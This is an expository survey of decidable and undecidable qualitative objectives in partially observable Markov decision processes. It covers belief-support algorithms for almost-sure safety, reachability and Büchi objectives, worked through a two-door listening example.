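# Decidable qualitative objectives in partially observable Markov decision processes

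## The model, the objectives and the table of results

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that acts in a random environment without seeing its exact state. At each step the agent picks an action, the state changes at random, and the agent receives an observation that may give only partial information about the new state. Åström introduced the model in operations research in 1965, and it spread through artificial intelligence after Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra published *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1998). *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists robot navigation with noisy sensors and treatment planning under an uncertain diagnosis among the model's uses.

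In most applications, the agent tries to maximize a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less. Formal verification, the field concerned with proving systems correct, starts instead from requirements, such as that the agent must eventually reach a goal or must never enter a forbidden state. A qualitative question about such a requirement is whether some strategy meets it with probability 1, or with probability above 0. An algorithm that answers this question for every POMDP exists for some kinds of requirement but not for others.

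### The two-door example

An agent faces two doors, one with a hazard behind it and the other with a way out. The hidden state is L if the hazard is on the left and R if it is on the right, each with probability 1/2 at the start. The agent has three actions: open left, open right and listen. Opening the hazard's door leads to a state Bad, and opening the other door leads to a state Exit. Both states are visible, so the agent knows when it has arrived, and both are absorbing, so no action leads out again. Listening leaves the hazard where it is.

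The example has two versions, which differ only in what the agent hears when it listens. In version A, each listen reveals the hazard's side with probability 0.1, and otherwise the agent hears nothing. In version B, each listen gives a hint, "left" or "right", which is correct with probability 0.85, so no hint is conclusive.

Version B is a simplified form of the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues. In their problem, the agent loses 1 for each listen, earns 10 for opening the good door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. After every opening, the tiger moves to a random side. When later rewards count for less, the best plan is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. An agent that follows this plan opens the wrong door about 3% of the time, which is reasonable when errors carry a fixed penalty. Version A is closer to a variant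 in *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024), where each listen has a 0.05 probability of proving which side the tiger is on and otherwise gives an ordinary hint.

A POMDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a finite set of observations, a starting distribution over the states and a transition function T. The number T(o, q′ | q, a) is the probability that taking action a in state q leads to state q′ and produces observation o. In version A, T(left, L | L, listen) = 0.1 and T(nothing, L | L, listen) = 0.9. In version B, T(left, L | L, listen) = 0.85 and T(right, L | L, listen) = 0.15. A run is an infinite sequence of states, actions and observations in which every step has positive probability.

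Some authors attach observations to states instead of transitions. This doesn't affect decidability, since each form converts to the other in polynomial time, as Belly and colleagues point out. The state-based form may need extra states. In the door example, L would split into copies according to what the agent heard last.

Two extreme cases come up often. If every observation identifies the state, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). If there is only one possible observation, the agent is blind, and a strategy without randomness is a fixed sequence of actions. A blind POMDP is also called a probabilistic automaton. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) describes several classes between these extremes.

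### Strategies, beliefs and belief supports

A strategy is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, based on the observations and actions so far. Once the strategy is fixed, the process is purely random, so every event considered here has a definite probability. If memory is unlimited, then for every randomized strategy there is a pure (deterministic) strategy that attains at least as high a probability, although the randomized strategy may need less memory.

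*Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) describes a strategy as a machine with a set of memory states and two rules. One rule updates the memory after each action and observation, and the other picks the next action from the memory state and the current observation. A strategy is finite-memory if a finite set of memory states suffices, and memoryless if one state does. In version A, an agent that listens until it learns the side and then opens the other door needs only three memory states before it acts: side unknown, hazard left and hazard right. In version B, a counter from −3 to 3 is enough for an agent that acts once one side leads by three hints.

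The belief is the probability distribution over states given what the agent has observed. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(q) = [Σₚ b(p) · T(o, q | p, a)] / [Σᵣ Σₚ b(p) · T(o, r | p, a)]

The numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways of arriving in q while seeing o. The denominator rescales the results so that they sum to 1. In version B, a first hint of "left" raises the probability of L to 0.5 · 0.85 / (0.5 · 0.85 + 0.5 · 0.15) = 0.85. Every further "left" multiplies the odds of L against R by 0.85/0.15 = 17/3, and every "right" divides them by the same number. The odds therefore depend only on the difference between the two counts, and with n more hints for one side than for the other, they are (17/3)ⁿ to 1 in favor of that side.

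The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives positive probability. It records which states are possible but not how likely they are. Updating it requires no arithmetic. If the support is S and the agent takes action a and receives observation o, the new support contains every state that the process can reach from some state in S under a while producing o. In version A, the support starts as {L, R} and shrinks to {L} or {R} when a listen succeeds. In version B, it stays {L, R} however long the agent listens, even though the belief can take infinitely many values.

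Because a POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports, algorithms can use them as the states of a finite, fully observed process, the belief-support MDP. In this MDP, an action can lead from a support S to each support that some possible observation would produce. The exact probabilities of these transitions are a matter of convention, and Belly and colleagues make them equal.

A belief-based strategy chooses actions using only the current belief support, which some papers call the "belief". In version A, such a strategy is enough. The agent listens at {L, R}, opens the right door at {L} and opens the left door at {R}. In version B, the support before opening is always {L, R}, so the agent must choose with the same probabilities at every step, whatever hints it has received. If it ever opens a door, it reaches Exit with probability exactly 1/2.

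### Objectives

An objective is the set of runs that count as success. Five kinds matter most.

- A reachability objective requires the run to visit a target state at least once.
- A safety objective requires it never to visit a bad state.
- A Büchi objective requires it to visit target states infinitely often, as when a patrolling robot must keep coming back to its base.
- A coBüchi objective requires it to visit bad states only finitely often. Mistakes are allowed, but they have to stop at some point.
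- A parity objective gives every state a whole number, its priority, and requires the largest priority seen infinitely often to be even.

Parity objectives include Büchi and coBüchi objectives as special cases, and can express every requirement in linear temporal logic, a standard language for specifying how a system should behave over time. A Büchi objective is a parity objective in which target states have priority 2 and all others have priority 1. For coBüchi, bad states have priority 1 and all others have priority 0. Several papers, including the one by Chatterjee and colleagues, define parity by the smallest priority instead of the largest. Subtracting every priority from a large enough even number converts one convention into the other.

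Reachability is a special case of both Büchi and coBüchi. If target states are absorbing, a run that visits one stays there forever, so it visits targets infinitely often and non-targets only finitely often. Safety is likewise a special case of both if bad states are absorbing.

The natural aim in the door example is a reach-avoid objective, which requires the agent to visit a target state, here Exit, and never visit a bad state, here Bad. Both states are absorbing, so a run that reaches Exit never visits Bad, and the objective is equivalent to reaching Exit. The safety condition alone is trivial to satisfy, since an agent that listens forever never visits Bad, but such an agent never reaches Exit either.

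### Sure, almost-sure, limit-sure and positive winning

A strategy is sure winning if every possible run under it meets the objective, including runs of probability 0. It is almost-sure winning if the objective holds with probability 1, and positive winning if the probability is above 0. A POMDP is limit-sure winning if, for every ε > 0, some strategy, which may depend on ε, meets the objective with probability at least 1 − ε. Sure winning implies almost-sure winning, which implies limit-sure winning, which implies that some strategy is positive winning.

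Positive winning is easy in both versions of the example. The agent opens a door at once and reaches Exit with probability 1/2.

In version A, the agent can win almost surely by listening until it learns the side and then opening the other door. The probability that n listens in a row reveal nothing is 0.9ⁿ, which tends to 0. The agent needs ten listens on average, and the chance that it still knows nothing after 44 is just under 1%. Since it never opens a door on a guess, it reaches Exit with probability 1. The strategy is not surely winning, because it is possible for every listen to fail forever, even though this has probability 0. No other strategy is surely winning either. After any finite number of failed listens both sides remain possible, so opening a door then allows a run that ends in Bad, and never opening one allows a run that never reaches Exit.

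Version B is limit-sure and not almost-sure. Suppose the agent listens until one side leads by n hints and then opens the opposite door. Since the hints favour the true side, such a lead arrives with probability 1. The agent is then wrong with probability 1/(1 + (17/3)ⁿ):

| Lead in hints | Probability of opening the wrong door |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.55% |
| 4 | 0.097% |
| 5 | 0.017% |

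Reaching a lead of three takes a little over four listens on average. A large enough lead makes the probability of error arbitrarily small, so the agent wins limit-surely.

However, no lead brings the probability of error to zero. Any strategy that ever opens a door does so after finitely many hints, which leave both sides with positive probability, so the agent lands in Bad with positive probability. A strategy that never opens a door also fails. The value, which is the supremum of the success probability over all strategies, is 1, but no strategy attains it.

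For safety objectives, sure and almost-sure winning coincide, as Chatterjee and colleagues note. A run that violates a safety objective does so after finitely many steps, and every possible finite prefix of a run has positive probability. A strategy that is safe with probability 1 is therefore safe on every run. For richer objectives the two criteria differ, and one may want to combine them. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) treats strategies that win surely for one parity objective and almost surely for a second.

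### What an algorithm can decide

The results use three terms from complexity theory. A problem is in NLOGSPACE if a machine that can guess solves it with working memory that grows only logarithmically with the input size. Finding a path in a graph is one such problem. A problem is NLOGSPACE-complete if it is in NLOGSPACE and is as hard as any problem there. A problem is EXPTIME-complete if it can be solved in time exponential in the input size and is as hard as any other such problem, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however much time it has.

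With no restriction on the strategy's memory, the results are these:

| Objective | Positive winning | Almost-sure winning | Limit-sure winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | NLOGSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Büchi | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| coBüchi | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable |
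| Parity | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The first two columns follow the 2009 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues, who supplied the missing bounds and took the undecidability results from earlier work. The third follows the summary in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013). The two papers disagree on one entry, positive reachability. The 2013 paper lists it as complete for polynomial time, which would make it harder than NLOGSPACE unless the two classes are equal. The table keeps NLOGSPACE because the 2009 paper includes a short proof that the problem is path search in a graph.

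Nearly all of the difficulty comes from partial observation. Positive reachability is NLOGSPACE-complete whether or not the agent sees the state. Every other question in the first two columns, including those about parity, can be solved in polynomial time when the agent sees the state, but takes exponential time or is undecidable when the state is hidden.

A Büchi objective requires visiting target states infinitely often, and a coBüchi objective requires visiting bad states only finitely often. An algorithm can decide whether some strategy satisfies a Büchi objective with probability 1 (almost surely), but not whether some strategy satisfies it with probability above 0 (positively). For coBüchi objectives, the positive case is decidable and the almost-sure case is not. This reversal does not follow from the two objectives being complements, because the negation of "some strategy wins almost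 surely for Büchi" is a statement about all strategies, whereas positive coBüchi asks for a single one. In both undecidable cases the agent may need infinite memory to win, and Chatterjee and colleagues observe that the undecidability proofs depend on this.

Version B belongs in the limit-sure column. It is easy to settle by hand, as above, but undecidability means that no single method settles the limit-sure question for all POMDPs. For reachability, even if the best probability of reaching the target is guaranteed to be either above 2/3 or below 1/3, no algorithm can always tell which, a result that Fijalkow and colleagues trace to work by Condon and Lipton from 1989. The value of a safety objective, by contrast, can be approximated as closely as one likes in every POMDP, according to the same paper. If no strategy is safe with probability 1, then every strategy fails with at least some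 fixed positive probability, so safety has no counterpart of version B, and its limit-sure question has the same answer as its almost-sure one.

There is also a practical reason to ask about probability 1. The transition probabilities in a model are usually estimates, and Chatterjee and colleagues argue that qualitative answers are less sensitive than numerical ones to errors in the estimates. For example, version A stays almost-sure winning if 0.1 is replaced by any other positive chance of revelation. Limit-sure answers can be more sensitive. If the accuracy of the hints in version B were 0.5 instead of 0.85, listening would give no information, and the best achievable probability would drop from 1 to 1/2.

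Questions with a threshold strictly between 0 and 1, such as whether some strategy reaches the target with probability at least 0.9, are undecidable for every objective in the table. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) gives a recent proof for reachability, by reduction from the halting problem. The qualitative questions matter because some of them, unlike the threshold questions, have exact algorithms that work on every POMDP.

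## Deciding almost-sure safety with belief supports

Almost-sure safety has the simplest algorithm of the exponential-time questions in the table. The algorithm lists the belief supports, then repeatedly deletes those from which the agent cannot be certain of staying safe. The algorithms for positive safety and positive coBüchi use it as a first step.

### Updating the support

Suppose that observations belong to states, so that each observation o stands for a class C(o) of states that look alike. After action a and observation o, the agent updates its support S in two steps. It first collects Post(S, a), the set of all states that a can reach in one step from some state in S. It then keeps the states that match what it sees:

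U(S, a, o) = Post(S, a) ∩ C(o)

If this set is empty, o cannot follow a from S. When observations belong to transitions, as in the door example, the two steps merge into the single update given earlier, and U(S, a, o) stands for its result.

In the door example, opening the left door from {L, R} can lead to Bad or to Exit. The agent sees which one it has reached, so the new support is {Bad} or {Exit}. If the two states looked the same, the new support would be {Bad, Exit}.

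The idea of using sets of possible positions as the positions of a new, fully observed game goes back to Reif's *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (1984). Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues call it the knowledge-based subset construction in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007). They show that the update yields exactly the states that are possible given the whole history, so an agent needs to remember only the current support to track where it might be. They also extend the construction from safety to every objective that depends only on the agent's actions and observations.

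For safety, the observations need not reveal whether the current state is bad, because a support counts as bad if it contains any bad state. The 2009 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues achieves the same effect by splitting each new support into its good and bad states.

### Why the exact probabilities drop out

Sure and almost-sure safety coincide, as noted earlier, because a run that breaks the objective does so after finitely many steps. If a possible run under a strategy σ visits a bad state at step k, its probability up to that point is

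b(q₀) · ∏ᵢ σ(aᵢ | hᵢ) · T(oᵢ, qᵢ | qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ), with i going from 1 to k,

where b is the starting belief and hᵢ is the history of actions and observations before step i. Every factor is positive, so the product is positive too, whatever the exact values. For example, if an agent in version B opens the right door after three hints of "left", the run in which all three hints are wrong has probability 0.5 · 0.15³, or about 0.17%.

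Only the possible runs matter, so changing a positive transition probability to another positive value does not affect the answer. One can even replace chance with an opponent who picks freely among the possible successors, as Chatterjee and colleagues do to apply results about games to POMDPs.

The drawback is that rare events count as much as common ones. If opening the correct door led to Bad with probability one in a million, no strategy that opens a door would be almost surely safe.

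### The algorithm as a greatest fixpoint

Let W₀ be the set of all supports that contain no bad state. Each round keeps the supports from which some action is certain to lead back into the current set:

Wᵢ₊₁ = {S in Wᵢ : for some action a, U(S, a, o) is in Wᵢ for every o that can follow}

The algorithm stops when a round deletes nothing, and the remaining set W is the winning region. W is a fixpoint, which means that another round leaves it unchanged. The empty set is also a fixpoint, but it identifies no winning supports. Because the algorithm starts from all the candidates and deletes only when necessary, W is the greatest fixpoint, which contains all the others.

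Every support in W is winning. From a support in W, the agent takes an action that passed the test, so the next support is also in W, whatever the observation. The true state always belongs to the current support, and no support in W contains a bad state, so the agent never reaches a bad state. This strategy is belief-based and needs no randomness.

Induction on the rounds shows that every strategy fails with positive probability from any support outside W. If a support contains a bad state, the process is already in a bad state with positive probability. If a round deletes S, then every action from S has a possible observation that leads to a support outside the current set. By the induction hypothesis, every strategy fails with positive probability from that support, and therefore also from S.

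The order of choices in the test matters because the agent must settle on one action for the whole support before it sees the next observation. *On Reif's algorithm for games of incomplete information* (2015) shows what can go wrong otherwise. Reif's algorithm also tracks a set of possible positions, but on the player's turn it picks what the player will see next and keeps the positions that match. This is sound in Reif's games because his definition requires positions that look alike to offer the same visible successors. The note gives a small game without this property, in which the algorithm reports a win for a player who loses. In the door example, the corresponding mistake would let an agent at {L, R} choose to see Exit. In a POMDP the agent chooses only the action, so the test has to cover every observation that may follow.

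### The two doors, with and without listening

The objective here is only to avoid Bad, not to reach Exit. The relevant supports are {L, R}, {L}, {R}, {Exit} and {Bad}, and W₀ contains all of them except {Bad}. The table lists the actions that pass the first round's test.

| Support | With listening | Without listening |
|---|---|---|
| {L, R} | listen | none |
| {L} | listen, open right | open right |
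| {R} | listen, open left | open left |
| {Exit} | all | all |

With listening, every support in W₀ has an action that passes, so the algorithm stops at once with W = W₀. This holds in both versions, since listening never leads to Bad.

If the agent cannot listen, opening either door can lead from {L, R} to {Bad}, so the first round deletes {L, R}. It keeps {L} and {R}, and the second round changes nothing. Opening the right door is safe from L and opening the left door is safe from R, but the agent cannot tell which state it is in, and no single action is safe from both. The agent therefore has no safe strategy from {L, R}, even though it has one from {L} and one from {R}.

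Limiting the number of listens shows why the algorithm needs repeated rounds. Suppose the agent in version A has a battery that lasts for k listens, can see the charge, and must open a door once the battery is empty. Let {Lⱼ, Rⱼ} be the support in which j listens remain and the side is unknown. The first round deletes {L₀, R₀}, where the agent can only open a door. The second deletes {L₁, R₁}, because the last listen may reveal nothing and lead to {L₀, R₀}. Each later round deletes the support with one more listen remaining, until round k + 1 deletes the starting support, {Lₖ, Rₖ}. The algorithm keeps every support in which the agent knows the side.

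### Subsets of winning supports

If S is a winning support, then every nonempty subset S′ of S is winning too. An agent that starts from S′ can play as if its support were S. Every run that can then occur could also have occurred from S, and none of those runs visits a bad state.

The fixpoint gives a second proof. Removing states from a support can only remove states from its successors, so U(S′, a, o) is a subset of U(S, a, o). If the current set contains every subset of each of its supports, then whenever S passes a round with action a, S′ passes with the same action. Each round therefore preserves this property, and W₀ has it because a subset of a set without bad states has no bad states. In the 2007 paper, Chatterjee and colleagues prove a more general form for all sets that their fixpoint formulas can define.

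Because of this property, if {q} is losing for some state q, the algorithm can delete every support that contains q. A solver also needs to store only the maximal winning supports, since they determine the whole winning region. The union of two winning supports can still be losing, as {L} and {R} showed when the agent could not listen.

### The number of supports and the running time

All states in a support that follows an observation look alike, so the support lies inside a single class. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) builds this into its definition of a belief support. A class of k states has 2ᵏ − 1 nonempty subsets, so if the class of observation o has k(o) states, the number N of supports satisfies

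N ≤ Σₒ (2ᵏ⁽ᵒ⁾ − 1)

For example, a POMDP with 20 states in four classes of five has at most 4 · 31 = 124 supports. If the 20 states all look alike, the bound is 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575. The amount of computation depends more on the size of the largest group of states that the agent cannot tell apart than on the total number of states.

Every round except the last deletes at least one support, so there are at most N + 1 rounds. Each round computes at most one update for each combination of support, action and observation, and each update takes polynomial time. Because N is less than 2ⁿ for n states, the total running time is at most 4ⁿ times a polynomial, which is exponential in the size of the input.

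A more careful implementation avoids rechecking everything in each round. When it deletes a support, it removes the actions that can lead there, and it deletes any support that has no actions left. It handles each transition of the belief-support MDP only once, so its running time is linear in the size of that MDP, which may be exponential in the size of the POMDP. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) obtains the same kind of bound for a safety fixpoint over observations, linear in the size of the graph that its algorithm works on.

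Reif obtained a doubly exponential time bound for his hardest games because their descriptions are compact. The number of positions can be exponential in the length of the description, and taking sets of positions adds a second exponential. A POMDP lists its states explicitly, so only taking sets of states adds an exponential. That exponential is unavoidable in the worst case, since almost-sure safety is EXPTIME-complete.

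### Value 1 implies an almost-sure strategy

If no strategy is almost surely safe, a single positive lower bound on the probability of failure holds for all strategies. Belly and colleagues use this bound to show that a safety objective with value 1 always has an almost-sure winning strategy.

If the algorithm deletes the starting support, every pure strategy has a run that reaches a bad state. From any deleted support, the strategy's action can lead to a support deleted in an earlier round or to one with a bad state. Repeating this produces a chain of supports that ends with a bad state. No support occurs twice, so for n states the chain has at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps. Each state in a support of the chain has a possible predecessor in the support before it, so tracing back from the bad state gives such a run.

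Let β be the smallest positive transition probability. If the starting state is known, the run has probability at least β to the power 2ⁿ − 1. If the start is random, the bound is this number times the smallest positive starting probability. The bound does not depend on the strategy, and it extends to randomized strategies because they are equivalent to random mixtures of pure ones. The value is therefore strictly below 1, so sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide for safety objectives.

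The bound is usually very loose. In the battery example, the best plan is to listen until the side is known or the battery is empty, then guess if the side is still unknown. With k listens, this plan fails with probability 0.5 · 0.9ᵏ, which is 17% for ten listens. The bad run then has eleven steps, so the bound is 0.5 · 0.1¹¹, or only 5 · 10⁻¹². With 44 listens the failure probability drops to about 0.5%, and larger batteries reduce it further. But each battery size is a different POMDP with a fixed, positive minimum failure probability, whereas in Version B with a reachability objective, a single POMDP allows any number of listens.

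Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, make this gap as large as possible. They make the bad states absorbing and give the agent a reward of 1 for each step in a safe state and 0 for each step in a bad one. Next to every original transition they add one that reveals the new state and one that visibly resets the process to its start. If the original POMDP has an almost surely safe strategy, the agent can still stay safe almost surely, because a revelation only shrinks the support to one of its subsets, which is still winning. If it has none, each new attempt after a reset has at least a fixed positive probability of reaching a bad state, so the process eventually reaches one with probability 1. The best long-run average reward is therefore 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Any estimate with an error below 1/2 would decide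 almost-sure safety, so computing such an estimate is EXPTIME-hard.

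## Deciding almost-sure reachability and Büchi objectives

For a safety objective, the agent only has to keep bad states out of its belief support. For a reachability objective, it also has to make progress, and the support alone does not show whether it will. Solving almost-sure reachability on the belief-support MDP with standard graph algorithms can wrongly report either a win or a loss for the agent.

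### Where the belief-support MDP goes wrong

The method needs a rule for deciding which supports count as targets. A support could count if all of its states are targets, or if at least one is. Each rule fails on some POMDP with a single action.

Suppose the agent starts in state s, which moves to an absorbing target t with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays in s, and both states give the same observation. The agent reaches t with probability 1, since the chance that it is still in s after n steps is 1/2ⁿ. But the support becomes {s, t} after one step and never changes after that. If a support counts as a target only when all its states are targets, the support MDP never reaches one, and the method wrongly classifies {s} as losing.

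Now suppose that s moves either to t or to a dead end u, each with probability 1/2, and that t and u look alike. The support becomes {t, u}. If the method only requires the support to contain one target state, it reports a win, although the agent reaches t with probability only 1/2.

If targets are visible, meaning that no target looks like a non-target, the two rules agree, but the method can still fail. Suppose s₁ and s₂ look alike, and the agent starts in each with probability 1/2. State s₁ moves to a visible target t with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays put, while s₂ always stays put. In the support MDP, each step from {s₁, s₂} either leads to {t}, with the same positive probability every time, or leaves the support unchanged, so the process reaches {t} with probability 1. In the POMDP, an agent that starts in s₂ never reaches t, so the true probability is 1/2. The support MDP gives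 the wrong answer because it draws each new support using only the current one, as if the agent's state were redrawn from {s₁, s₂} at every step.

Belly and colleagues prove that if some strategy in the POMDP almost surely reaches a given set of supports, then some strategy in the support MDP does too. The example with s₁ and s₂ refutes the converse. Belly and colleagues also show that parity objectives raise the same difficulty as hidden targets, because the support MDP can have a winning strategy when the POMDP has none, and vice versa, whether a support takes the highest or the lowest priority among its states.

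### An algorithm on pairs of state and support

We can fix this by tracking the true state q together with the support S. When the agent takes action a, the pair (q, S) moves to (q′, U(S, a, o)) with probability T(o, q′ | q, a), which is the actual probability in the POMDP. The agent sees S but not q, so it must act the same way at all pairs that share a support. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* calls this kind of model, in which the observation is the support itself, a belief-observation POMDP.

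First make the target states absorbing, which is harmless because only the first visit counts. For a reach-avoid objective, make the bad states absorbing as well. No path then leads from a bad state to a target, so the algorithm needs no separate rule for bad states. It starts with W as the set of all supports and repeats two steps:

1. For each support S in W, keep an action a if U(S, a, o) is in W for every observation o that can follow.
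2. Delete S from W if it contains a state q such that no path of kept actions leads from (q, S) to a pair whose state is a target.

The algorithm stops when step 2 deletes nothing. Step 1 applies the test from the safety algorithm to each action, for the support as a whole. Step 2 checks each state in the support separately, and the paths for two states may use different actions.

The algorithm gives the right answer on all three examples. When s and t look alike, a path leads from (s, {s, t}) to (t, {s, t}), so the algorithm keeps the support {s, t}. When t and u look alike, u has no path to the target, so the algorithm deletes {t, u}, and then {s}, because the only action from {s} can lead to {t, u}. In the third example, it deletes {s₁, s₂} because s₂ has no path to the target.

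### The two doors

In the door example, the target is Exit. W initially contains every support, so step 1 keeps every action. Step 2 deletes only {Bad}. In the second round, step 1 drops every action that can lead to {Bad}, and the result of step 2 depends on what listening reveals.

| Support | Kept actions | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| {L, R} | listen | stays | deleted |
| {L} | listen, open right | stays | stays |
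| {R} | listen, open left | stays | stays |
| {Exit} | all | stays | stays |

In version A, listening can reveal the side, so a path leads from (L, {L, R}) to (L, {L}) and on to Exit, and the same holds for R. In version B, the only action kept at {L, R} is listening, which never changes the support, so neither L nor R has a path to Exit. The third round changes nothing. The agent can therefore win almost surely from {L, R} in version A but not in version B. This matches the earlier direct argument.

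### Why random choice among the kept actions wins

*Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* describes a winning strategy that chooses uniformly at random among the kept actions at each support in W. The strategy is belief-based, and Step 1 guarantees that the support never leaves W. Once the strategy is fixed, the pairs form a finite Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on the current pair.

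Let m be the number of pairs. By step 2, each pair has a path of at most m kept actions to a target. The agent follows that path with positive probability, because it plays every kept action with positive probability and every transition on the path is possible. Let ε be the smallest of these probabilities over all pairs. If the agent hasn't yet reached a target, it reaches one within the next m steps with probability at least ε. The probability that it hasn't reached one after k blocks of m steps is therefore at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows.

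It remains to check that the algorithm never deletes a winning support. The success probability of a strategy from a belief b is

Σ_q b(q) · (success probability from q),

where q ranges over the support. The weights are positive, so the sum is 1 only if the strategy succeeds with probability 1 from every state in the support. Whether a strategy wins almost surely therefore depends on the support and not on the exact belief.

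Suppose the algorithm has deleted no winning support so far, and let σ be a winning strategy from a winning support S. If σ used an action that could lead to a losing support, it would fail with positive probability. So the actions σ uses lead only to winning supports, which are all still in W, and step 1 keeps these actions. The strategy also reaches a target with probability 1 from each state q in S, so at least one path of kept actions leads from (q, S) to a target. Step 2 therefore does not delete S.

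The final set W is thus exactly the winning region. If any strategy wins almost surely, however much memory it uses, some randomized belief-based strategy does too. As with safety, the answer depends only on which transitions are possible.

The strategy may be slow. In version A, an agent that has learned the side opens the correct door or listens again with equal probability, so it needs 12 steps on average instead of 11. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* proves that the expected number of steps is doubly exponential in the number of states in the worst case, and for some POMDPs no almost-sure winning strategy avoids this.

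### Randomness can replace memory

A belief-based strategy needs no randomness for safety objectives, but it sometimes does for reachability. Suppose an agent faces two doors that look alike. One is permanently locked, and the other sticks but opens with probability 1/2 on each pull. The agent doesn't know which is which, and a failed pull never rules out either possibility, so the belief support stays the same until a door opens.

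A deterministic belief-based strategy must pull the same door every time, so it gets out with probability 1/2. Pulling a random door each time succeeds with probability 1/4 per pull, so the agent gets out almost surely, after four pulls on average. Alternating between the doors also gets the agent out almost surely, after 3.5 pulls on average, but the agent must remember which door it pulled last.

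Both doors pass the test in step 1, because pulling the locked one does no harm. In step 2, the path to the target uses the left door in one state and the right door in the other. Choosing doors at random covers both paths, so the agent does not need to know which state it is in. Chatterjee and colleagues note that, in general, strategies without randomness also suffice for almost-sure reachability if they have exponential memory.

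### Running time

A POMDP with n states has at most n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs. In the earlier 20-state example, the bound is 4 · 5 · 2⁴ = 320 pairs if the states form four observation classes of five, and 20 · 2¹⁹, or about 10.5 million, if they all produce the same observation.

In each round, a single backward search from the targets finds all the paths in time linear in the size of the graph of pairs. As with safety, every round except the last deletes a support. The total running time is therefore at most quadratic in the size of the graph, in line with the bound in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, and again at most exponential in the size of the POMDP.

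### Two published constructions

Baier, Bertrand and Größer proved in *On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata* (2008) that almost-sure reachability and Büchi objectives are both decidable. They covered the subject again in a longer journal article, *Probabilistic omega-automata* (2012). Chatterjee and colleagues credit the 2008 paper with the exponential-time upper bound.

The 2008 proof also uses pairs of a state and a support, but treats them as the states of a fully observed MDP. A strategy in that MDP can see the true state and act on it, which the construction partly compensates for. If an action can take the true state directly into the target, the process moves to the goal with probability 1/2. Otherwise it draws a new true state at random from the non-target states that the whole support could have reached.

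The door example without listening shows that this is not enough. A visible starting state leads to L or R with probability 1/2 each, so the agent has to guess and reaches Exit with probability at most 1/2. If the safe door opens directly onto Exit, the construction gives the correct answer. Opening the right door at (L, {L, R}) leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise to Bad, the only non-target state that the support could have reached.

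If a visible corridor separates the safe door from Exit, opening the safe door no longer enters the target directly, so the construction uses the ordinary transition. A strategy that sees the true state opens the right door at (L, {L, R}) and the left door at (R, {L, R}). It always reaches the corridor and then Exit, so the construction returns a win with probability 1. An agent that cannot see the true state still succeeds with probability only 1/2.

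The construction as printed can therefore wrongly classify a losing instance as winning. Making actions depend only on the support, as in the algorithm above, fixes this. The theorem still holds because that algorithm decides the same question in exponential time.

A different gap appears in Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*. They restate the almost-sure reach-avoid problem as reachability on the belief-support MDP and present the two problems as equivalent. In their version a support counts as a target if all of its states are targets. The equivalence needs two conditions that the paper does not state:

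- Targets must be visible. Otherwise the support {s, t} from the first example makes the support MDP report a loss where the agent wins.
- Every state in each support that the strategy can visit must have a path to the target under the actions that the strategy uses. Otherwise the support MDP can report a win for {s₁, s₂}, although s₂ never reaches the target.

The paper's main SAT-based algorithm avoids the second problem because its constraints require a path for each state separately. Junges and colleagues report that the SAT-based search and the support MDP gave the same winning regions on their benchmarks. However, the support-MDP computation finished on only three of the twelve instances, so this is limited evidence that the gap is harmless in practice.

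### From Büchi to reachability

Under a Büchi objective, the agent must keep returning to target states after its first visit. Baier and colleagues reduce this problem to reachability of a single new state, Goal, which is visible and absorbing. Whenever the process is in a target state, the next action leads to Goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise has the same effect as in the original POMDP.

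To see why this works, fix a strategy and let N be the number of visits to target states in a run of the original POMDP. Each visit gives the process a chance of 1/2 to exit to Goal, so it survives N visits with probability 1/2ᴺ. In the new POMDP, therefore,

P(never reach Goal) = E[1/2ᴺ],

where E is the average over runs of the original POMDP and 1/2ᴺ counts as 0 if N is infinite. This average is 0 exactly when N is infinite with probability 1. A strategy thus reaches Goal almost surely in the new POMDP if and only if it meets the Büchi objective almost surely in the original one.

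The reduction adds only one state, so the pair algorithm still takes exponential time. The reduction also preserves belief-based strategies. Halving a positive probability leaves it positive, and the agent can see whether it has reached Goal, so until then its support is the same in both POMDPs. The exact belief may differ, because a process that has not yet exited is less likely to have visited many targets, but a belief-based strategy depends only on the support. Randomized belief-based strategies therefore suffice for almost-sure Büchi objectives as well.

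For example, suppose version A is changed so that Exit leads back to the start, with the hazard again behind a random door, and the objective is to visit Exit infinitely often. In the reduced problem, the algorithm again deletes only {Bad}. The agent can listen until it knows which door hides the hazard, open the other door and start over. It visits Exit once every 12 steps on average and never enters Bad.

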